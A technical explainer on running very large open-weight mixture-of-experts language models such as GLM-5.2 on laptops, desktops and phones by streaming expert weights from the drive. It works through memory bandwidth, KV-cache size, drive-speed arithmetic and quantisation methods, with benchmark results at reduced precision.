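# Running large language models on consumer devices by streaming weights from disk, and what it means for controlling who can use them

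## Weights, tokens and the memory of a consumer device

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities come from its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training and used to compute each prediction. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them. Most people reach the largest models through services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run in data centres on chips with very fast memory. Some developers also publish their weights as files, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machine. The largest of these files are many times bigger than a laptop's memory, but programmers have found ways to run these models by storing each weight in fewer bits and leaving most of the weights on the solid-state drive until a calculation needs them. This matters for policy because the United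 States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and some proposals for governing AI assume that a powerful model needs hardware a government can track.

### Writing one token at a time

The program first cuts text into tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. The list for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 154,880 entries, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. The model computes a probability for every token on its list, based on the text so far. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs.

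Each run passes through a stack of layers, 78 of them in GLM-5.2. A layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that the feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of the weights in an ordinary model.

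The model first processes all the tokens in the user's prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. During prefill, the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token of the prompt, so the limit is usually how fast it can multiply. During decode, it uses each fetched weight for only one token and spends most of its time waiting for the next weights to arrive. Patel and Singh conclude that writing speed depends far more on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that memory can supply, than on how fast the processor does arithmetic.

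Data centres partly escape this limit by answering many users together. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the arithmetic grows with the number of simultaneous conversations, while the work of fetching the weights does not. A person running a model at home usually has one conversation going, so the device does all the fetching for each token without spreading that work across other conversations.

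### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Llama 3 70B, which Meta published in 2024, is a dense model with 70 billion weights.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in most of its layers with many small ones, called experts. A small component called the router chooses a few experts to process each token. The first three layers of GLM-5.2 are dense, meaning that they keep the single feed-forward network. Each of the other 75 has 256 experts, from which the router picks 8 for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. The router chooses separately for each token in each layer, so neighbouring tokens may use quite different experts.

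Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total counts all the weights in the file, and the active parameters are the ones that take part in writing one token. The GLM-5 Team (2026), in *GLM-5*, gave 744B total and 40B active for the first model of the series, and Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 with the same two figures. (The numbers in the published file actually add up to about 753B, by SemiAnalysis' count. The difference is about one per cent.)

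Developers like the design because it lets a model grow without a proportional increase in the work per token. Between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, total parameters more than doubled from 355B, while active parameters rose only from 32B to 40B. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory manufacturer SK hynix, compares Kimi K2.5, an MoE model with one trillion weights and 32B active, with the dense Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi scores 87.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Llama 73.3%, although Kimi uses less than a tenth as many weights per token. Llama is more than a year older, so better training must account for some of the gap.

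The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the storage a model needs. The router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them must be stored where the device can read them.

### How large the file is

The size of a model's file follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. A 70B dense model at that precision takes up 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits at some loss of accuracy, shrinks the file in proportion.

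| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 70B dense model | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. For example, *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* is listed on Hugging Face at 419.3 GB. It is a conversion for colibrì, a free program that runs very large MoE models on ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 is a further-trained version of GLM-5.2 with exactly the same layout, so the formula predicts 372 GB for both. The file is larger because every group of 64 weights has its own scaling factor and some parts of the model stay at 8 bits, which brings the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. Ha and colleagues' figure for Kimi K2.5 in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, 562.5 GB for a trillion weights, also works out at 4.5 bits, so adding an eighth to the formula's answer is a fair rule for files of this kind.

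In the same conversion, experts make up about 97% of the MoE model's file. There are 19,200 of them, 256 in each of 75 layers, and at 21.2 MB each they take up about 407 GB. The router selects 600 of them for each token.

### The KV cache

Besides the weights, the KV cache also needs memory. The attention part of each layer uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, its keys and values, and the program stores them in this cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Prefill builds the cache for the prompt, and decode adds an entry for each new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* compares the cache to a notebook, private to one conversation, which the model rereads in full at every step.

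Patel and Singh give its size, at 16 bits per number, as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for a key and a value, and the last for the two bytes that each number occupies. (Heads are the parallel units into which a layer divides its attention.) Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128, which comes to about 0.33 MB per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens, some 3,000 words, needs 1.3 GB. At 131,072 tokens, the length of a long book, the cache reaches 42.9 GB and is larger than the model's own weights at 4 bits.

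Newer models compress the cache. GLM-5.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. Over 78 layers, that is about 0.09 MB per token at 16 bits, or 12 GB at 131,072 tokens, excluding a smaller index that its attention also uses. At the longest text the model accepts, a little over a million tokens, the cache would still take 94 GB. Filling a machine's memory with weights therefore leaves little room for a long document.

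### Where the weights can sit

A gaming desktop can store a model's weights in three places. Graphics memory sits on the graphics card beside the graphics processor (GPU), the chip best suited to a model's arithmetic, and is the fastest and usually the smallest. Main memory serves the central processor (CPU) and is several times slower but easier to extend. The solid-state drive is much slower than both, but it holds far more and keeps its contents when the power is off.

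Valve, which runs the games shop Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. In July 2026, 25.9% of the surveyed computers had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs*. The 16 GB figure is probably too high. HotHardware notes that the most common graphics cards are cheaper ones with less memory, and suspects that the survey counts main memory as graphics memory on some machines. eTeknix reports that 16 GB is also the most common amount of main memory, found on 40% of surveyed PCs.

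The CPU and GPU in Apple's computers share a single pool of memory, called unified memory, so the GPU can work on a model too large for the separate memory of almost any gaming card. The operating system and every open program also use this pool. The amount of memory varies widely with price. The cheapest MacBook Pro of October 2026 costs $1,999 and has 16 GB (Tsai, 2026, *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)*), while Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists configurations with up to 128 GB. NVIDIA and AMD now sell small desktop machines whose CPU and GPU also share memory, such as NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB and costs $4,699.

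Phones also use a single shared pool of memory. The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB, no more than its predecessor, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026), and 256 GB to 2 TB of storage, according to 91mobiles' *Apple iPhone 18 Pro Specifications*. Apple advertises 50% more memory bandwidth than the previous generation but gives no absolute figure. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* links the increase to leaks about a 96-bit memory bus. At the transfer rates Ha and colleagues list for this type of memory in small desktops, such a bus would supply roughly 100 GB/s.

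The table compares these machines. The gaming desktop's bandwidths are the nominal figures for a GeForce RTX 5060 Ti graphics card and two channels of DDR5-6000 main memory.

| Device, late 2026 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 100 GB/s (estimate) | 256 GB to 2 TB |
| MacBook Pro, cheapest (M6 chip) | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | 1 TB |
| MacBook Pro, largest memory (M5 Max chip) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 2 to 8 TB |
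| Gaming desktop: graphics memory | 8 to 16 GB | 448 GB/s | (shared with the row below) |
| Gaming desktop: main memory | 16 GB, often more | 96 GB/s | typically 1 to 2 TB |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 4 TB |

Drives are much slower than memory. Apple says the drives in MacBook Pros with M5 Pro and M5 Max chips reach up to 14.5 GB/s (MacRumors, 2026), and many PC drives reach about half that. In one of its published measurements, colibrì read a model's experts at 6.3 GB/s.

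The Mac Studio is an exception among desktop machines. Apple (2026) offers it with up to 512 GB of unified memory, enough to hold all of a 4-bit GLM-5.2, and a memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s. Few households will own one, since even a version with half that memory costs $11,219 at the University of Michigan Tech Shop (*Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*). TechSpot reports that memory chip prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 50% in the second, as manufacturers turned their production towards AI data centres.

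### Open-weight models, and a file that does not fit

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though the licence may set conditions. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, while Meta attaches its own agreement to Muse Spark Open. Either way, the downloaded file works without a connection to the developer, and the developer has no technical way to recall it.

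The colibrì catalogue is reasonably representative of the large open-weight models that home users can run in late 2026. All the models listed below are MoE models.

| Model | Total weights | Size of the download |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 167 GB |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 309B | 172 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 429 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816B | 176 to 505 GB |
| Inkling | 975B | 514 GB |
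| Mistral-Large-4 | 1,000B | 233 GB |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 1,020B | 564 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800B | 1,560 GB |

Most of these files use between four and five bits per weight. The file for Mistral-Large-4 and the smallest one for Muse Spark Open use fewer than two. Many people run much smaller models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 23 GB download that fits in the main memory of a well-equipped PC and so runs without streaming weights from the drive.

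The large models fit on the drive but not in memory. The cheapest MacBook Pro could store two copies of the 429 GB GLM-5.2 file on its 1 TB drive, but the file is 27 times the size of its memory. Even a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory can hold less than a third of the file in memory. An iPhone with 2 TB of storage can store Kimi K3, whose file is 130 times the size of the phone's memory.

Patel and Singh assume that all the experts of an MoE model must stay in memory, and keeping them there is sound practice in a data centre. Ha and colleagues simulated a DGX Spark that had to fetch weights from its drive, and its speed fell below ten tokens per second, which they consider impractical for real use. colibrì's developers accept the loss of speed. Their program keeps the parts of GLM-5.2 that every token uses in main memory, about 10 GB, and fetches experts from the drive as the router selects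 them. Any expert not already in memory therefore loads at the drive's speed, which is at most 14.5 GB/s on the best-equipped MacBook Pro, compared with 614 GB/s from memory.

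## How the bytes read per token set the speed

The speed of a program that streams weights depends mainly on how many bytes it reads from the drive per token and how fast the drive delivers them.

### The time for one token

Suppose that a token needs B gigabytes of the weights stored on the drive. A share h of them is already in memory, left over from earlier tokens, and the drive delivers W gigabytes per second. The drive alone then takes this many seconds:

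drive time per token = (1 − h) × B ÷ W

For an MoE model, h is the hit rate of the expert cache, the memory where the program keeps recently used experts. Each percentage point added to the hit rate cuts the drive time by a larger fraction when the rate is already high. Going from 0% to 50% halves the drive time, and so does going from 80% to 90%.

The processor must also fetch the weights from memory and calculate with them. This takes an additional time C, which is at least the size of the active weights divided by the memory bandwidth. GLM-5.2's 40B active parameters take up about 20 GB at 4 bits, so C is at least 0.21 seconds on a gaming desktop with 96 GB/s of main memory bandwidth.

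A program that finishes reading before it starts calculating needs the sum of the two times:

time per token = (1 − h) × B ÷ W + C

A program that could do both at once throughout would need only the longer of the two:

time per token = max((1 − h) × B ÷ W, C)

Overlapping disk reads with computation can therefore at most double the speed, and only when the two take equal time. Real programs achieve only part of the possible overlap, because the router cannot choose a layer's experts until the previous layer has finished. Within a layer, colibrì fetches the missing experts while the processor works on those already in memory.

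W also depends on how the program reads. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives ordinary flash storage a page size of 4,096 bytes and a delay of tens of microseconds per read. A program that read one page at a time, waiting 50 microseconds for each, would get only 0.08 GB/s. Drives reach their advertised speeds by fetching many pages in parallel, which works well for experts because each expert is a block of about 20 MB.

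### Two models at 5 GB/s

A dense 70B model at 4 bits needs all 35 GB of its weights for every token, so each token takes 7 seconds on a drive that delivers 5 GB/s. Keeping 16 GB of the model in memory would cut that to 3.8 seconds.

GLM-5.2 has ten times as many weights but reads less than a third as much data from the drive per token. *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*, by colibrì's author vforno, puts the routed experts for one token at about 11 GB, at roughly 19 MB per expert. In the newer GLM-5.3 conversion, each expert is 21.2 MB, and the total per token is 12.7 GB. With no cache hits, reading 11 GB takes 2.2 seconds. At a 60% hit rate, the program reads 4.4 GB, which takes 0.88 seconds.

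| Model | Hit rate | Read per token | Drive time at 5 GB/s | Drive time at 14.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 70B | 0% | 35 GB | 7.0 s | 2.4 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 11 GB | 2.2 s | 0.76 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 60% | 4.4 GB | 0.88 s | 0.30 s |

Adding the desktop's 0.21 seconds of memory time to the 0.88 seconds gives 1.09 seconds per token, or 0.9 tok/s. If the two overlapped perfectly, the speed would be 1.1 tok/s.

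The same division works for models that fit in memory, with memory bandwidth in place of W. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a dense 70B model reads about 40 GB per token in practice and writes 8 to 12 tok/s on Apple's M4 Max chip, so it reads weights at 320 to 480 GB/s. On the same chip, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an MoE model with 5.1B active parameters, reaches 40 to 60 tok/s. It uses about a fourteenth as many weights per token but runs only about five times as fast, probably because the other work in each layer takes up a larger share of the time when there is less to read.

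### Many tokens from one read

Prefill applies each weight it reads to every token in the prompt, so a dense 70B model needs the same 7 seconds of reading whether the prompt has one token or a thousand. With a thousand tokens, reading takes 7 milliseconds per token, and computation probably limits the speed instead.

An MoE model benefits more slowly, because different tokens need different experts. If GLM-5.2's router picked 8 of the 256 experts at random for each token, n tokens would together need this many different experts in each layer:

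256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ)

| Tokens processed together | Different experts per layer | Read in total | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 GB | 11 GB |
| 10 | 70 | 96 GB | 9.6 GB |
| 100 | 245 | 337 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 256 | 352 GB | 0.35 GB |

Real routers favour some experts over others, so tokens share somewhat more experts than this. Even so, a long prompt makes the program read nearly the whole file. At 5 GB/s and with an empty cache, processing a 1,000-token prompt takes about 70 seconds of reading, while generating 1,000 tokens one at a time takes 37 minutes.

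Measurements show a similar gap between the speeds of prompt processing and writing. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports 535 tok/s for processing a prompt and 20 tok/s for writing, with a single user and a slightly pruned GLM-5.2 held entirely in memory. With DeepSeek V4 Flash partly on the drive, colibrì processed a 3,324-token prompt in 90 seconds, or 37 tok/s, and wrote at about 1.5 tok/s.

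Data centres get the same saving during decode by answering many users in one batch. By the table's arithmetic, a batch of 1,000 conversations produces about 31 tokens for every 11 GB read, while a home user gets one. Data-centre memory is also far faster. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated current GPUs with 12.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth each, more than 2,500 times the rate of a 5 GB/s drive. They found that the benefit of larger batches eventually levels off, because each conversation adds its own KV cache to read and more traffic between GPUs.

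Batching helps much less at home. colibrì can generate replies for up to 16 conversations at once, but 16 tokens with randomly chosen experts need 102 different experts per layer, compared with 128 if each token's experts were read separately. That saves only 20% of the reading, whereas a dense model would save 94% because every token uses the same weights.

### Is the drive always the limit?

colibrì's developers write that the disk sets the speed for large models, and on some machines it clearly does. *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* reports a PC that needed about 10 GB per token from a disk partition that could deliver only 0.65 GB/s. The formula predicts 15.4 seconds per token, and the measured time was 22.7. The post calls this proof that storage was the main constraint. That is a fair conclusion, although a third of the time must have gone on calculation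 or on reads slower than the drive's best rate.

In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) expected a similar result but got a very different one. His work laptop had an AMD Ryzen AI 9 365 processor, 61 GB of memory, an ordinary 1 TB solid-state drive and no GPU that colibrì could use. The model was a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from which another developer had pruned about half the experts, leaving 150B parameters in an 84.7 GB file. It has 43 layers of 132 experts, and the router picks six per layer for each token.

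Stevens had the model write 200 tokens, which took about three minutes (1.11 tok/s). The drive spent less than 11 seconds of that time reading, so an infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed to at most about 1.18 tok/s, a gain of 6%.

The main reason is probably that the laptop's memory was large for this model. It could hold more than half of the file, and the experts for one token take up less than 4 GB. Even at 7 GB/s, 11 seconds of reading is only about 0.4 GB per token, so roughly nine tenths of the requested weights must already have been in memory. Stevens expects the small ceiling to apply to other machines with drives of this class, but that seems too broad. A laptop with 25 GB of memory can cache only a few per cent of GLM-5.2's experts, so its drive has to supply most of the weights for each token.

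The laptop's main memory, at 96 GB/s, could supply 4 GB of experts in 0.04 seconds, yet each token took 0.9 seconds. Most of that time must have gone on calculation or other work in the program. Stevens notes that the laptop's slower cores and limited power supply may have lengthened the calculation time, but he did not measure either effect.

With a faster program, the drive would have taken a larger share of the time per token. In Stevens's run, the drive was busy for about 0.055 seconds per token and everything else took about 0.85 seconds. If a better program did that other work ten times as fast, with the same reads and no overlap between the two, it would generate about 7 tok/s and the drive would account for 39% of the time. An infinitely fast drive would then raise the speed to almost 12 tok/s. This is consistent with *PagedMoE* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose much faster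 engine spent about half of its decode time waiting for the drive.

Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes a case between these extremes. A desktop with 128 GB of memory and a 3 GB/s drive ran GLM-5.2 at 0.42 tok/s, with a 69% hit rate and colibrì set to skip the experts the router weighted least. Waiting for the drive took 40% of the time and calculating with the experts took 47%. Removing the drive wait would give about 0.7 tok/s. The author mentions another user who reached 1.10 tok/s with the same processor and model. That user had a faster drive, but this alone can't explain a speed above 0.7 tok/s, so different settings or a longer warm-up must have contributed.

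On some machines, reading from the drive takes up little of the time per token. Bartlett (2026), in *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, ran a 177B model at 8.7 tok/s on a machine with 32 GB of main memory, reading 25 MiB from the drive per token. At 5 GB/s, reading that much takes about 5 of the 115 milliseconds per token, although it would take longer in many small reads.

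### What faster storage would change

For each token, a faster drive shortens only the time the program spends waiting for data. Reading from two drives on separate controllers let colibrì generate tokens 37.5% faster. If the second drive doubled the reading rate and reading did not overlap with computation, reading from the single drive had taken about 55% of the time per token.

Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and SanDisk announce new High Bandwidth Flash* puts the best server drives at 28 GB/s. At that rate, GLM-5.2 with a 60% hit rate would need 0.16 seconds of drive time per token. This is less than the 0.21 seconds that the gaming desktop's main memory takes, so an even faster drive would help little.

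Phone storage is about to improve by a similar factor. UFS 4.1, the standard in many high-end phones, has a theoretical limit of 4.64 GB/s, and its successor, UFS 5.0, reaches 10.8 GB/s, according to Kioxia's *New Era of On-device AI Driven by High-speed UFS 5.0 Storage* (2026). Smartprix's *Samsung Announces UFS 5.0 Storage With Up to 10.8GB/s Speeds* reports that Samsung planned to start mass production of UFS 5.0 in the last quarter of 2026 and expects the first phones that use it in 2027.

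Kioxia, which makes these chips, expects phones to load a whole model into memory before using it. It says UFS 5.0 makes this practical for models of up to about 10 GB, compared with 3 to 4 GB for UFS 4.1. Faster storage would then shorten the wait for the first word but not speed up the rest of the answer. With streaming, it would speed up every token. The 11 GB of experts that GLM-5.2 reads per token would take 1.0 second to load instead of 2.4, but colibrì also keeps roughly 10 GB of weights in memory, which would leave almost no room for anything else on a 12 GB phone.

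High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would be a much larger step. Manufacturers would stack flash chips as they already stack the chips of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in data-centre GPUs. The first three columns below come from Ma and Patterson's comparison, in which the HBF figures are targets. The last column is the 20 GB that GLM-5.2 uses per token divided by the bandwidth.

| Storage | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Time to read 20 GB |
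|---|---|---|---|
| One HBF stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.012 s |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.012 s |
| One DDR5 memory module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.39 s |
| One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 5 s |

A single HBF stack could hold the whole 429 GB GLM-5.2 file, and its target bandwidth would allow about 80 tok/s. Existing flash falls well short of that target. Son and colleagues project 0.35 TB/s per stack with today's fastest flash, and their simulations show that this would often force data centres to use smaller batches than they can with HBM. One person at home would be much less affected, since 0.35 TB/s would still allow about 17 tok/s.

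Flash also wears out as it is rewritten. This hardly matters for weights, which stay the same from one answer to the next, but the KV cache changes with every token. Even durable flash can reliably take at most 100,000 write cycles, and Son and colleagues found that keeping the cache in HBF on a busy server would, in most cases, exceed that limit within three years. Ma and Patterson conclude that machines using HBF will still need ordinary memory.

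Sandisk and SK hynix published the first open HBF specification in August 2026. NAND Research's *HBF Announcement* (2026) lists three speed grades, from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s. Sandisk plans to deliver samples in 2027 and start mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026). Sandisk had earlier aimed to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2026 (Sandisk, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

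Owners of existing computers will not be able to add high-bandwidth flash because the stacks sit inside the same package as the GPU, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Flash Getting Stacked High-Bandwidth Version* explains. Each stack may draw up to 80 watts. The two companies are aiming it at servers, and Ma and Patterson list how to design it for mobile devices as an open research question.

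## Quantisation: storing weights in fewer bits

How much accuracy a model loses when its weights are stored in fewer bits depends on the number of bits, the rounding method, the task and, to a surprising degree, the model.

### Rounding with a shared scale

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number. Several weights share one scaling factor, called the scale, and the program multiplies the whole numbers by it to get approximate weights back:

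stored number = round(weight ÷ scale)

recovered weight = scale × stored number

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example −8 to 7. Dividing the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and −0.08 by a scale of 0.1 and rounding gives 1, −3, 7 and −1. Multiplying these by 0.1 recovers each weight to within 0.03. If the only levels are −1, 0 and 1, the scale has to be 0.7 to preserve the largest weight, and the other three round to zero.

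| Weight | Stored at 4 bits, scale 0.1 | Recovered | Stored as −1, 0 or 1, scale 0.7 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.08 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Weights with these three levels are called ternary, and each carries about 1.6 bits of information.

Rounding can shift a weight by up to half the scale, and the scale grows quickly as the number of bits falls. If the levels are symmetric around zero, the scale is a seventh of the largest weight at 4 bits, a third of it at 3 bits and equal to it at 2 bits. Many formats also store an offset, so that the levels can cover a range of weights that isn't centred on zero without any levels being wasted.

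In the PagedMoE paper, Lin and colleagues measured how much quantisation changed the combined output of the experts in Qwen3.5-397B, an MoE model. With every expert at the same precision, the output differed from the original by 15% at 4 bits, 30% at 3 bits and 55% at 2 bits. These errors do not translate directly into wrong answers, so measuring any loss in answer quality requires testing the whole model.

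### One scale for each group

A single large weight can make rounding less accurate for all the others that share its scale. If the example had a fifth weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0 and the original four would become 0, 0, 1 and 0. Most formats therefore give each small group of weights its own scale. The overhead per weight is the number of bits in the scale divided by the number of weights in the group, so a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight.

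Two common 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and Q4_K, use 4.25 and 4.5 bits per weight including the scales, according to *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised versions of popular models.

jlnsrk's *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container (~370 GB)* describes a conversion of a very large model for colibrì, with one scale for each row of thousands of weights. The GLM-5.3 conversion for colibrì on Hugging Face has a scale for every 64 weights and is 49 GB larger, mostly because of the extra scales. These scales also make the program read about an eighth more data per token.

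### GPTQ and AWQ

Rounding every weight to the nearest level keeps the weights close to their original values, but users only notice changes in the model's output. GPTQ (2023) and AWQ (2024), which are designed to limit changes in the output directly, became the standard starting points. Both methods first run sample text through the model and record the inputs each layer receives.

GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that change the layer's output as little as possible on the recorded inputs X. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProQuant*, write this as

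minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W stands for the original weights. The method works through the weight matrix one column at a time:

1. Round the weights in the current column.
2. Work out how far this has shifted the layer's output.
3. Adjust the columns that are not yet rounded to cancel as much of the shift as possible.
4. Move to the next column.

Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two inputs, both always equal to 1, with weights 0.14 and 0.33 and a scale of 0.1. The exact output is 0.47. Ordinary rounding gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1, which makes the output 0.04 too low, so it adds 0.04 to the second weight before rounding it. The second weight becomes 0.37, which rounds to 0.4, and the output is 0.5. The second weight is further from its original value than with ordinary rounding, but the error in the output falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

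AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs, because rounding errors in those weights have the greatest effect. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor. A weight of 0.14 would normally round to 0.1. If AWQ doubles it to 0.28, it rounds to 0.3, and with the input halved it acts like a weight of 0.15. *Qwen3.5 9B unsloth mlx* explains that shrinking the inputs can be built into the preceding step of the model, so it takes no extra time when the model runs.

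### More bits for sensitive layers

Most home users download quantised models as GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file can store each part of the model at a different precision.

Unsloth tried 121 combinations on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small MoE model, to find out which parts are most sensitive to quantisation. It measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original's (the KL divergence). The attention weights were especially sensitive. Two of the three matrices in each expert could be stored in 3 bits with little change, and the third was slightly more sensitive. This helps with large MoE models, where the experts take up nearly all the space.

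In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) made a mixed file of this kind for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671B weights. They stored the experts' most fragile matrices in 6 bits for the first two MoE layers, 4 bits for every fourth layer after that and 3 bits for the rest. The file averages 3.59 bits per weight and takes up 281 GB. Its average score on nine tests was 0.3% below the original's, compared with 1.8% below for llama.cpp's standard 3-bit file, which takes up 298 GB.

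These files use more bits per weight than their names suggest. The "4-bit" version of DeepSeek-R1 that Zhao and colleagues tested averages 4.82 bits per weight, and the two "2-bit" recipes average 2.70 and 2.91.

Extra precision in the layers that every token uses can also slow the model down. In turintech's *GLM-5.2-MaxMin108-GGUF*, a heavily compressed version of GLM-5.2, everything except the routed experts makes up 14% of the file but about 69% of the bytes read per token. Reducing the precision of those parts made the model generate text 12 to 14% faster but lowered its scores slightly.

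### Models released at 4 bits

Some developers now publish models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, with most of the weights already at about 4 bits. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF* lists a lossless version at 162 GB, only 7 GB larger than the 4-bit one. The model's 284 billion weights would need 284 GB at 8 bits, so DeepSeek must have released most of them at around 4 bits.

A developer can avoid much of the loss by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. This is called quantisation-aware training. Google used it for Gemma 3. Unsloth (2026) tested the 12B version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it scored 67.07% at 4 bits and 67.15% at 16 bits. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues considered the technique impractical for very large models because it needs so much memory and time. That is a serious obstacle for anyone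 compressing a finished model, but less so for a company that is training the model anyway. The experts are the natural place to save bits because they hold most of the weights.

For people running such a model at home, the 4-bit file is the original, and there is no better version to compare it with.

### How much large models lose

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of a very large MoE model at different precisions. They used DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same design, and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average bits per weight in the column headings.

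| Test | R1, 8 bits | R1, 4.8 bits | R1, 3.8 bits | R1, 2.7 bits | V3, 8 bits | V3, 2.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.0 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.6 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 43.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 29.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.5 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 38.3 | 15.4 |

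At 4.8 bits, the losses were barely larger than the random variation between runs, which was 3 to 6 points for R1 on AIME. At under 3 bits, R1 still did well, while V3 lost more than half its score in competition maths. The R1 file used Unsloth's mixed-precision recipe, and the V3 file used llama.cpp's standard one. Zhao and colleagues did not test both recipes on the same model at under 3 bits, so part of the difference may come from the models. But R1 did better on maths and science with the 2.7-bit mixed-precision file than with the standard 3.8-bit file, which suggests that the recipe matters a great deal.

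V3's losses also varied widely by type of task. The same file lost 4 points on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 23 points in competition maths.

Results for newer models are similar. Lin and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with PagedMoE, which varies the precision of each expert from token to token. With the experts' weights averaging 2.5 bits, the model scored 90.5% on primary-school maths problems, compared with 92.6% for the official 8-bit version, and the two scored almost the same on three sets of multiple-choice questions. These tests are easy for such a model. On the 198 GPQA questions, the 4-bit version scored 2.5 points higher than the official one, which is well within the margin of error.

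Unsloth reports that its 3-bit DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 75.6% of the problems in Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages. *DeepSeek V3.1 BF16* gives 76.3% for the full model in thinking mode.

The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, by Benjamin Marie, reports tests of compressed versions of Qwen3.5-397B, including one below 2 bits per weight. At 2.8 bits per weight, or about 137 GB, the model performed almost exactly like the original, which takes up about 800 GB. A version with mostly ternary weights took up 94 GB and made about 18% more errors, which would lower a score of 80% to about 76%. Marie used only 750 questions, 50 of them from GPQA, so small differences would not have shown up.

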